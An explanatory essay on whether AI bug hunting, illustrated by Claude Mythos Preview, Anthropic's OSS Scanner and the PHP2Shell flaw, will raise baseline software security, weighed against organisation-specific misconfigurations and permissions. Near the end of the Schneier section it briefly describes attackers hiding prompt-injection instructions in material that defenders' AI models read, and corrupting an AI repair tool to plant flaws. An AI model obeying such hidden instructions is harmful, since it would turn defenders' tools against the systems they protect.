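# Will AI bug hunting create a baseline of software security? The argument and the case for layered defences

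## Software flaws and how AI systems search for them

AI bug hunting is the use of AI models to search software for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. During 2026 it grew from an experiment into routine work for large software makers, as models began finding hundreds of serious flaws, some ten or twenty years old, in browsers, operating systems and the software behind websites. Some defenders expect continuous searching to use up the flaws that attackers depend on, permanently raising the minimum level of security, or baseline. Others answer that every organisation sets up its systems differently and makes its own mistakes in doing so, which determined attackers will keep exploiting. They advise organisations to layer several safeguards rather than rely on the baseline.

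### The vocabulary

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its setup that someone can use to make a system do something its owner forbids, such as revealing a private file. Most bugs, such as a misaligned button, give an attacker nothing useful. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that a single severe bug is usually not enough to take over its Firefox browser, and that real attackers generally have to chain several exploits together.

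A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has released no fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. Many writers use the term more narrowly, including Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which uses it for flaws previously unknown to the developers. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a fix, but is still open on systems whose owners have not installed it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. The fix shows attackers where the mistake was, and an unpatched machine is safe only until someone turns that fix into an exploit.

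Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared international catalogue. A typical entry, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544 (GCVE-0-2026-17544)* (2026), on the site of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives a title, a sentence on what goes wrong, the affected versions and the body that assigned the number. Counting CVE numbers is a poor way to count flaws because one number can cover many bugs. Mozilla, for example, groups the bugs its own staff find, and in one Firefox release a single number covered 154 of them.

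A severity rating estimates how much harm a flaw could do. The common scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, and a score rises if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account and needs no help from the victim. Mozilla uses words instead of numbers, so a "high" bug is one that ordinary browsing can trigger, a "moderate" one requires unusual and complex steps from the victim, and a "low" one is a nuisance. Mozilla generally rates a bug without first building an exploit, and assumes that someone with enough patience could exploit any bug that causes certain kinds of crash.

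### One flaw from beginning to end

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers fixed CVE-2026-109618, one of two related flaws that the press nicknamed PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that when a web request ran out of its allotted memory, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Under the right conditions, a stranger could use this to run code on the server.

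Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, traces the mechanism to PHP 5.3, released in 2009, though without having seen a working exploit for versions that old. Signs of the flaw surfaced in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the developers then could not agree on a fix. The proposed fixes risked breaking older programs, giving attackers new ways to crash servers, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to run code through the flaw, so it did not look urgent, and work on it stalled and restarted for months.

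In 2026 researchers scanned PHP with AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported the flaw and its full consequences. The fix became the PHP Foundation's top security priority, but by Daubois's timeline a proposed repair appeared only on 25 September. It was finished on 18 October, by which time it touched 390 files. Details leaked on 20 October, and PHP released the fix on the 21st, a day ahead of plan and 71 days after the report. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, which made it a zero-day for four days.

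With the release, the zero-day became an N-day. PHP supplied the fix for version 8.2 and later, but older versions no longer receive updates. Greig cites a count by the scanning service VirusTotal of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Not all of those addresses are confirmed to be vulnerable, but the security group Cisco Talos estimates that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by late October there had been real break-ins but no wave of them yet. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists a gap in the PHP2Shell fix among the seven further critical vulnerabilities that PHP patched on 19 November.

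Remediation is the security term for checking a reported flaw, fixing it, releasing the fix and installing it on running systems. It ends only when the last machine with the old code is upgraded or taken out of service, and nobody can say when that will happen for PHP 5.3. A fix always applies to a particular version. Debian's *CVE-2026-7260*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists one package as vulnerable to a different PHP flaw and another as fixed, both for the same Debian release.

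### How people searched before

The oldest method is human review, in which specialists read the code and think about what could go wrong. In the 2024 audit of PHP, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, working for the French firm Quarkslab, read the code to form hypotheses and then ran tests to confirm or refute them. They found 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications. But the PHP Foundation notes in *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. Skilled reviewers are scarce, and they choose the most rewarding targets. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues in the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that this scarcity has protected plenty of dull software that no expert ever bothered to examine.

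Static analysis automates part of code review by using a program to inspect code without running it and flag patterns that often go with mistakes. It is fast and covers all of the code. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, simple pattern matching works well for some kinds of flaw but often raises more false alarms or misses more flaws.

Fuzzing automatically tests a program with huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which make it fail. It needs little understanding of the code and has found many flaws, but it tends to miss mistakes that appear only under a very unlikely combination of conditions. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model nonetheless found a flaw there that fuzzers and human reviewers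 had missed for sixteen years. It began as a harmless oversight in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it. The program used the number 65,535 to mean "nobody owns this part of the picture", but it also numbered the parts of each picture without an upper limit. Real videos have only a handful of parts, so the numbering never reached 65,535 and the two meanings never conflicted.

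The FFmpeg mistake is a memory-safety flaw, meaning that the program reads or writes memory it should not. A simpler example is a program that reserves space for eight letters of a surname and never checks the length. If someone enters "Featherstone", the first eight letters fit, and "tone" overwrites whatever the program had stored next to them.

In a logic flaw, each instruction runs correctly and nothing crashes, but the program does something its owner didn't intend. For example, a library website might let readers look up their past loans by card number. If it checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the card is theirs, any reader can see any other reader's loans.

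### How an AI search runs

An AI search guesses and then tests, as the Quarkslab auditors did, and repeats this across a whole body of code. In the version that Carlini and colleagues describe, they put the program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems. Inside it, the model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and choosing its next move. The model begins by ranking the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or checks who a user is might get a 5.

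The researchers then start many copies of the model, each assigned a different file, beginning with the files most likely to contain a flaw. The prompt is a paragraph that essentially asks the model to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads its file and guesses what might go wrong. For the surname program, the guess would be that there is no room for a ninth letter. The model writes a test that should trigger the failure if the guess is right, and runs the real program on it. If the program handles the test correctly, the model drops the guess or refines it and tries again, sometimes using a debugger to see what happens inside the program. At the end, it either states that it found nothing or submits a report with steps to reproduce the failure.

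A fresh copy of the model then judges from the report whether the bug is real and interesting. This step also filters out real bugs that would matter to only one user in a million. Another reason to separate finding from confirming is that an agent doing both at once often dismisses real flaws, as the Open Source Security Foundation warns in its October guidance for developers (OpenSSF, 2026). At Anthropic, human specialists checked the most serious reports before the software's maintainers saw them. In 198 such checks, the specialists' severity ratings exactly matched the model's 89% of the time.

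An AI model searches differently each time it runs, so whether it finds a flaw depends partly on luck. OpenSSF advises developers to repeat searches until they stop turning up anything useful. Carlini and colleagues ran their search about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

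Engineers call the program around the model a harness. It gives the model code, tools and tests, and checks what the model reports. Mozilla built its harness on its existing fuzzing tools and learned that, besides finding bugs, the system had to recognise duplicates, track and sort the bugs, and get fixes shipped. The system took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers who received the bugs.

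### Why testing cut the false reports

A few years ago, most of these methods would have produced useless results. Mozilla tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws by reading risky code without running it, but gave up on scaling the method because too many of the reports were wrong. Outsiders also sent AI reports to open-source projects, and OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the first flood of these as predominantly "AI slop". A report that takes seconds to generate can take a volunteer hours to check. Daubois's *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) explains that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it.

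Running the test moves that work from the maintainer to the machine. For memory-safety flaws, a reliable check is AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches a program as it runs and raises an error when the program touches memory it should not. A model can write a persuasive description of a bug that does not exist, but the description will not trigger that error. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and all of them proved real.

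A test alone cannot confirm a logic flaw, because whether a behaviour is a flaw depends on what the software was meant to do. If one reader can log in to the library website and open another's loans, that is a flaw only if the library did not intend it. Carlini and colleagues say that their model reliably tells intended from actual behaviour, and it found several ways to log in without a password. They also concede that they lose their near-perfect means of checking when they look for logic flaws. A login page is an easy case because everyone knows what it is for, but a company often has no document that settles who may see which records.

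Confirming a flaw is easier when someone has written the intended behaviour as a rule that a program can check. After PHP2Shell, the PHP developer Sebastian Bergmann wrote such a rule for memory, under which nothing that outlives a web request may still point into the request's memory once it ends. *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026) describes how a run meant to confirm a known bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the variable at fault. The crash revealed a separate flaw, rated 9.2. Organisations could write similar rules about who may read what, though few people do so for their own settings.

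### Three meanings of "security baseline"

Much of the argument about a security baseline comes from people meaning different things by it. A baseline in maintained code means that the current versions of maintained software contain few flaws that anyone can find. A baseline in installed systems means that the software running in offices, hospitals and homes contains few such flaws. A baseline in successful attacks, the most ambitious of the three, means that few organisations suffer a break-in.

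Suppose a hospital buys its appointment software from a maker that has fixed every flaw its AI searches can find in the current version. The maintained code meets the baseline, but the hospital runs a four-year-old version because upgrading would cut the link to its X-ray department. An attacker can therefore use a flaw that the maker repaired long ago. Even if the hospital upgrades, a technician setting up the new version might let a cleaning contractor's account read every patient file. Criminals who already have the contractor's password could then log in and copy the records without using any flaw that the maker could fix.

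According to Ptacek, routers, printers and hospital equipment were full of flaws for years but were attacked less than they might have been, because the best attackers had more lucrative things to do. Cheap AI searches for flaws remove that protection.

Defence in depth, or layered defence, means using several different safeguards so that the failure of one does not give an attacker access to everything. In the hospital, the stolen password would have been much less useful if the system had also required a code from the contractor's phone and raised an alarm when one account began copying thousands of files.

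## The case that AI bug hunting will create a security baseline

The argument for a baseline has four premises. Any body of software contains a finite number of flaws. AI makes searching cheap enough to cover all of the code, where human experts could only sample it. Once defenders fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it in that code. And if developers search their code before releasing it, few new flaws replace the old ones. If all four hold, attackers gradually run out of zero-days in maintained code. The repaired code must still reach people's machines, and even supporters of the argument expect that to go badly for a while.

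### A finite number of flaws

Bobby Holley of Mozilla's Firefox team recalls in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry, Mozilla included, had quietly accepted it would never bring exploits down to zero. It tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste it. Defenders had to protect all of a huge program, while an attacker needed only one flaw and could pay an expert to spend months looking for it. Experts could find bugs that automated tools missed, so anyone who could afford them had a supply of flaws that defenders seldom found.

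Holley expects AI to close that gap. Mozilla has spent years studying the work of the best security researchers, and its staff have yet to see a kind of flaw that those researchers can find and Claude Mythos Preview cannot. They have also seen no bug from the model that an elite researcher could not have found. Holley concludes that the search for bugs can be finished. Firefox's programmers built it in modules so that people could reason about whether each part works correctly, which limits how complex its bugs can be. Holley doubts that later models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw.

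Mozilla can only compare bugs that somebody has found, so the comparison misses any flaw too subtle for today's researchers and models. Such a flaw does no harm while nobody can find it, but it becomes dangerous as soon as an attacker has a better tool than the defenders. Holley also worries that AI may write so much code that people can no longer understand the programs. Bugs could then become more intricate at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

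### A cheap search

Timothée Chauvin, who has studied the hacking abilities of AI models with the research group Epoch AI, describes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* how searching for bugs used to take so much skilled work that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's code. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling. Two people who each check a few rooms of an enormous building will rarely check the same room. Defenders could therefore fix every bug they found and still remove few of the bugs attackers had found.

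An AI model needs little preparation for each new program, so defenders can search far more of the code. Chauvin calls this dense sampling. Models have also become much better at finding vulnerabilities, with scores on CyberGym, an academic test, rising from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

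If each new model kept finding deeper flaws, defenders would never catch up. Chauvin thinks this is unlikely, and guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, no later model could find as many old flaws there. One reason for the guess is that nobody had searched most of this code before, so the easy flaws were still there for Mythos Preview to find. Another is that severe flaws tend to be simple. Writing an exploit can be very hard, but someone looking for flaws in the right file will often spot them.

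Chauvin expects some exceptions, including race conditions, where a program fails only if two events happen in an unlucky order, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, where Chauvin is least sure how much remains to be found. Firefox also fits the first reason poorly. A search by Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes, and an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more vulnerabilities.

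### Fixing a flaw for good, and before release

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI searches for flaws are even more valuable to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can use a flaw only until someone repairs it, whereas a patch denies it to every attacker "forever". This is true of the repaired version if the repair is complete. PHP's developers had to close a gap in their PHP2Shell fix a month after releasing it.

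Every fix for software already in use also creates an N-day, so Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027 for anyone slow to install updates, even though the code itself is getting safer. Searching before release avoids the problem, because nobody is running the faulty version yet. Schneier can imagine AI tools that find and repair flaws becoming an ordinary part of software development. He considers vulnerability-free code impossible, but thinks developers could ship code without any vulnerabilities that are easy to find. If the tools became really good, he thinks new code could be essentially free of vulnerabilities.

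### When both sides get better tools

Attackers can search with AI too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could remove the shortage of skilled people that has limited the number of attacks. Under Chauvin's rule for working out who gains, attackers are left with the flaws that they have found and defenders have not.

The numbers that follow are an invented illustration of that rule. Suppose a body of software has 1,000 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders, searching independently, find a share *d* and fix them all. On average, attackers keep 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws. If both sides are equally good, the results are:

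| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of those, fixed by defenders | Left to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 562.5 | 187.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 902.5 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 990 | 980.1 | 9.9 |

Better tools help attackers at first. When both sides go from finding 5% of flaws to finding 50%, attackers have five times as many usable flaws as before. The number then falls, but it returns to its starting level only when both sides find 95%. If Chauvin's guess of 70–80% is right and attackers could search equally well, they would have about four times as many usable flaws as they had at 5%.

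Garfinkel and Dafoe reached a similar result in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using formal models of conflict, several years before AI could search code this well. In their model of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours attackers while spending is low and defenders once it is high enough. They found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion.

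Defenders can avoid the bad results in the middle of the table if they get the better tools first. With defenders at 75% and attackers still at 5%, attackers are left with only 12.5 flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers such a head start by giving selected organisations access to its most capable models for security research. But if attackers then reach 75% and defenders have done nothing more, the number rises to 187.5.

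Defenders can use the head start to search again. If each round finds 75% of the remaining flaws, three rounds reduce 1,000 flaws to about 16. If attackers then find 75% of those, they have about 12.

This assumes that another round has the same chance of catching every flaw, including those earlier rounds missed. Suppose instead that the defenders' model cannot find 100 of the 1,000 flaws. Three rounds then leave about 114. Attackers with the same model would find about 11 of them, but attackers with a newer model that finds 75% of all flaws would find about 86. Repeated searching therefore protects well against attackers with an equal model but much less well against attackers with a stronger one, so defenders would have to search again whenever a stronger model appears.

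The table also assumes the two sides search independently. Chauvin suspects that attackers and defenders who examine the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose each side finds half of the flaws. If defenders have found 90% of the attackers' half, attackers keep 50 flaws instead of 250. But attackers can look where defenders have not. Chauvin notes that with fuzzing, they concentrate on code they know nobody fuzzes. If the overlap fell to 20%, they would keep 400.

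### What happened with fuzzing

Supporters of the baseline argument cite fuzzing as a precedent. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released by the security researcher Michał Zalewski in 2013, made fuzzing much easier to use. It randomly changes an input, tracks which parts of the program run, and keeps any input that reaches new code as the starting point for further changes. People worried that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did. But fuzzers later became a standard tool for defenders, and Anthropic believes language models will "eventually" follow the same path.

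Google's OSS-Fuzz did much to bring that about. It runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects and reports the failures to their maintainers. By November 2024, the service had reported and helped to fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, by Google's count. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a study of the zero-day market by the bug-reporting company HackerOne with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concluded that encouraging better discovery tools was a more efficient way to drain attackers' stock of zero-days. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* adds that this works much faster than paying rewards for individual bugs, especially in mature software.

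Yet in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source code that, according to VentureBeat, had gone undetected despite decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing.

Part of the reason is that somebody first has to write a fuzz target, a small program that feeds the random inputs to one part of the software. Chauvin points out that for many critical programs, the targets on OSS-Fuzz reach very little of the code. To reach more, Google had a language model write new targets, which added over 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects. The new targets exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing targets could not have found it.

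Code that a fuzzer reaches may still hide flaws. In cJSON, a library for handling data, Google found a new vulnerability in a function for which a person had already written a target. Covering a line only means that it ran at least once. In the surname program, a test with "Smith" runs the faulty line without error. Open Source For You describes a harder case in CGIF, a library that creates GIF images. Extensive fuzzing had missed a memory flaw that Opus 4.6 found by reasoning about how the compression method works.

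Finding new bugs by fuzzing also becomes more expensive as the search goes on. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured this on almost 300 open-source programs in a 2020 paper on the exponential cost of vulnerability discovery. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time may require doubling the machines again. If AI searches behave similarly, the move from 95% to 99% in the table could cost far more than the move from 5% to 50%. Attackers with the same tools would face the same costs, so the last flaws might remain undiscovered because nobody thinks they are worth the price of finding.

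A continuously fuzzed project does not run out of bugs either. Xiaogang Zhu and Marcel Böhme examined about 23,000 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported and found in 2021 that code changes had introduced 77% of them. The service was mostly catching new mistakes, as the fourth premise requires, but only after they had entered the project.

According to New York University's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, the university's computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue that automated patching and the safeguards built into AI models will not be enough against attacks that now cost less than a dollar. They would rather build software so that whole kinds of flaw cannot occur or cannot spread, using programming languages that prevent memory errors, sandboxes that confine each program, and mathematical proofs that code does what it should.

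### OSS Scanner

Anthropic is trying to repeat OSS-Fuzz with language models. On 8 October 2026 it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. It borrows its selection criteria from OSS-Fuzz. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, projects should be established and critical to infrastructure and users' security. Anthropic also considers how exposed they are to remote attacks and how many people and other programs depend on them.

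Anthropic created OSS Scanner because its models were finding flaws faster than people could check them. At launch, six months of searching had produced over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the totals were 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so if that sample is typical, most of the unchecked ones are probably real too. Projects that join OSS Scanner get their reports without waiting for a human review.

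*OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article in the German publication KIberblick, describes the procedure. A core maintainer applies and supplies instructions for building the program. Anthropic's models then search it in an environment without internet access, and other AI agents check what they find. The maintainers receive a batch of reports by email, each with an explanation and a test that reproduces the problem. Some also suggest a fix or identify the change that introduced the flaw. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that later scans look for both new flaws and old ones that earlier scans missed. Defenders in the illustration need this kind of repeated searching.

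Before the launch, Anthropic had professional testers examine 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one wrong. Cornelißen objects that the testers worked for Anthropic and that the sample contained no findings rated medium or low, which make up much of maintainers' work. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, 72 of 74 reports were valid. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers accepted only five of the first 45 reports as vulnerabilities, though Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says 36 more described ordinary bugs.

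The scanner is therefore better at finding problems than at determining whether they matter. Whether they matter often depends on the project's threat model, which describes the attackers and kinds of misuse the project aims to protect against. The Apache Software Foundation, which runs hundreds of open-source projects, had its scans follow such a model. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that this cut the cost by about a fifth and spared maintainers findings that their projects did not consider flaws. OSS Scanner lets maintainers give similar guidance.

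Participation is the weak point, as it was for OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen complains that this helps those who need it least, while a library that many other programs depend on, but that two people maintain in their evenings, must wait for Anthropic's reviewers. A volunteer project that did join might not read every report, and because unreviewed findings carry no deadline, a real flaw could go unread indefinitely. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for using its models, to pay for more of the work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the credits are for organisations that help open-source maintainers, including by automating scanning and patching.

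### Schneier's five unknowns

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that defenders can win, but only if they fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. His longer essay on instant software, programs that an AI writes on request for one user or organisation, lists five things that could decide the outcome.

The first is how well AI can search commercial programs whose source code is secret. Schneier believes models will soon find flaws in these programs by examining the copies customers receive. Secrecy would then no longer protect the programs, and their makers would need to search them as thoroughly as open-source projects search theirs.

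It is unclear how much better AI will get at writing secure code. In April 2026, when Schneier wrote, software that AI produced on request was generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because models learn from large amounts of insecure code. Tools that find flaws could help train better models. If AI learned to write reliably safe code, defenders would gain an enormous advantage.

He is less confident about repairs, his third unknown. Fixing a flaw without breaking something else often takes a broader understanding of the program than finding it. Customers also delay updates because they need to test them first, though AI could speed up the testing by running each update on a replica of the customer's systems. Many older programs and internet-connected devices have no security team, and some cannot accept updates. He expects attackers to concentrate on these systems if defenders can find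 their flaws but not repair them.

The fourth unknown covers how many flaws there are, how easy they are to find, whether AI will find the subtle ones, and how well attackers coordinate. Defenders can share the cost of searching, but attackers can also spread theirs by using one flaw against many victims. As flaws become scarce, each one becomes more valuable. Schneier expects attackers either to use a rare zero-day sparingly to avoid notice, or to use it on as many victims as possible before a fix arrives. A few remaining flaws could therefore still do a lot of damage.

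Last, attackers may attack the defenders' own AI systems. They can hide instructions in the material a model reads, which is called prompt injection, and Schneier is unsure whether anyone will ever solve this problem. He also recalls the "trusting trust" problem, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A corrupted programming tool can secretly plant flaws in everything people build with it, and an AI system that repairs software everywhere would be a very attractive tool to corrupt.

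Even if all five turn out well, Schneier expects attackers to go after something other than software flaws. They can deceive users, steal passwords, or exploit things that a system permits but its designers never intended, such as the hospital contractor's access to every patient file.

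## The case that flaws in individual deployments will keep targeted attacks possible

Even if makers removed every flaw from their products, attackers could still use the mistakes that organisations make when they set those products up. A deployment is software as one organisation runs it, and a deployment-specific flaw is a weakness that exists only in that organisation's combination of settings, permissions, connections and custom code, such as the hospital contractor's access to every patient file. Such a flaw works against only one victim, so it matters mainly in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses a victim and fits the attack to their systems.

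Security writers often call these flaws a "long tail", but they also use the phrase for other things. In *Security analysis is finally reaching software's long tail*, Maganti uses it for software that experts rarely examined because it did not seem important enough. Maganti works on one such program, part of the performance tool Perfetto, and has been receiving more security reports about it than ever before, all from AI searches. The reports describe ordinary product flaws, each of which can be fixed once for all users. Chauvin uses "long tail" for the many organisations of low or medium value that attackers used to leave alone. A small firm can belong to that group without having an unusual setup, and a large bank outside it can have many deployment-specific flaws.

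### What these flaws look like

The simplest kind is a risky setting. Suppose a technician at the hospital turns off the login on the backup control page during a test and forgets to turn it back on. Anyone who can reach that page can now delete the backups.

Excessive permissions are often left over from an old task. A payroll clerk who once helped move staff records to a new system may still have the administrator account that the move required, and anyone who steals the clerk's password gets an administrator's powers.

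Connected systems can also give each other too much access. If the laboratory system answers every request from the appointment system without checking who made it, whoever controls the appointment system can read the test results. Attackers used a connection like this when they stole the digital keys that Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft, used to reach its customers' Salesforce accounts, and copied data from those accounts.

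Organisations also lose track of machines. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, and finished installing the fix within days, but one application in an old part of its network kept running the faulty version. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, recount how attackers began exploiting the flaw on 13 May and went unnoticed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. The maker of Struts had already fixed the product, and Equifax's mistake was to rely on employees to know which software each application ran.

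In-house code is another source of flaws. The hospital's IT department might write a small program that copies appointments into the billing system. Nobody outside the hospital has the code, so no software maker or volunteer will search it for flaws.

Finally, some flaws arise only from a rare combination of options. Suppose one option in the appointment software lets patients reset their password with a code sent to their phone, and another lets them change their phone number by giving their date of birth. Either option might be acceptable alone, but with both switched on, anyone who knows a patient's date of birth can take over the account.

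### Why the maker's search misses them

A software maker searches its own product for flaws. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, for example, examines a program in a sealed environment that contains none of a hospital's accounts, connections or old servers, so even a perfect search of the product would miss every flaw that depends on them.

A maker can at least test its own product's options, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A product with 20 on/off options has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and testing them all at one minute each would take about two years.

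The problem is often easier than that number suggests. The phone-number flaw depends on only two options, and 20 options form just 190 pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, which makes 760 cases. Every test covers 190 of them, so eight well-chosen tests can cover them all. An AI model can also read the code and work out which options affect each other. But if the hospital connects three products with 20 options each, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion, and none of the three makers knows which other products the hospital uses.

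Permissions can combine in the same way. Suppose receptionists may reset the passwords of temporary staff, who often forget them. One temporary worker is on the IT help desk and may install programs on any office computer. The database manager logs in to the patient records from an office computer. Each of these permissions has a good reason, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. Nobody decided that receptionists should control the patient database, but an attacker with a receptionist's password could reset the help-desk worker's password, log in as that worker, install a program to take over the manager's computer and reach every record.

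Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) reports that BeyondTrust, which sells access-control tools, traced 11% of the completed investigations in its own research to such relationships between accounts and another 11% to excessive permissions. These figures do not measure how often real attackers use such paths.

A deployment can also make a product flaw harmless. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) gives the example of a web server whose vulnerable code no attacker can reach because of how its owner configured the network. Makers therefore cannot tell from the code alone which of their customers are in danger.

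### How intruders get in

Records of real break-ins give some idea of how often attackers need a product flaw. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. *M-Trends 2026* draws on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The table compares how attackers first got in, and some of its Mandiant shares come from SecurityWeek.

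| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% (20% a year earlier) | 32% |
| Stolen credentials, such as passwords | 13% (22% a year earlier) | 9% |
| Phishing, meaning deceptive messages | 16% (16% a year earlier) | 6%, email only (14% a year earlier) |
| Deceiving someone in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Access from an earlier break-in | not listed | 10% |

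Software flaws were the most common way in in both counts, and their share of Verizon's rose by more than half in a year. This gives the baseline argument some support, because removing product flaws would block that route. But more than two-thirds of the break-ins in each count began some other way.

The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon started counting deception in conversation separately. Under the old method, the share would have been 16%. The table also covers only the first step of each breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more often than they exploited flaws.

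The table omits misconfiguration because Verizon's count of entry routes excludes breaches caused by staff errors or misuse. Errors account for 8% of all breaches, down from 12% a year earlier, but that category also includes mistakes such as sending a document to the wrong person, and it misses much of the harm caused by bad settings. For example, if a theft occurred through the hospital contractor's account, Verizon's count of entry routes would include the stolen credentials but not the excessive permission.

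Mandiant's percentages cover only investigations in which its staff could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 10% for earlier break-ins also doesn't show how the first intruder got in. Results also vary by investigator and period. Cisco Talos, another security firm, found phishing behind more than half of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from about a third in the previous quarter.

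The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026. Every entry has a CVE number, so an unsafe permission in one hospital could never appear there, however much damage it did.

None of these sources measures deployment-specific flaws directly, but they show that attackers would still have several ways in after a perfect search of every product for bugs. How far an intruder can then get depends heavily on the victim's own setup. Google concludes from Mandiant's cases that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures.

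### When small targets become worth attacking

In 2025, CISA added about 240 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of those known to have been exploited, while about 4,000 were rated critical. Chauvin thinks most of the gap exists because attackers lacked the time to exploit more. Lack of time has limited attacks on individual networks even more, because an intruder has to learn how each network works.

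Murphy and Stone call the organisations that benefited from this "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Most of these businesses survived because attackers had better targets, and a year without an attack gave managers no reason to spend more.

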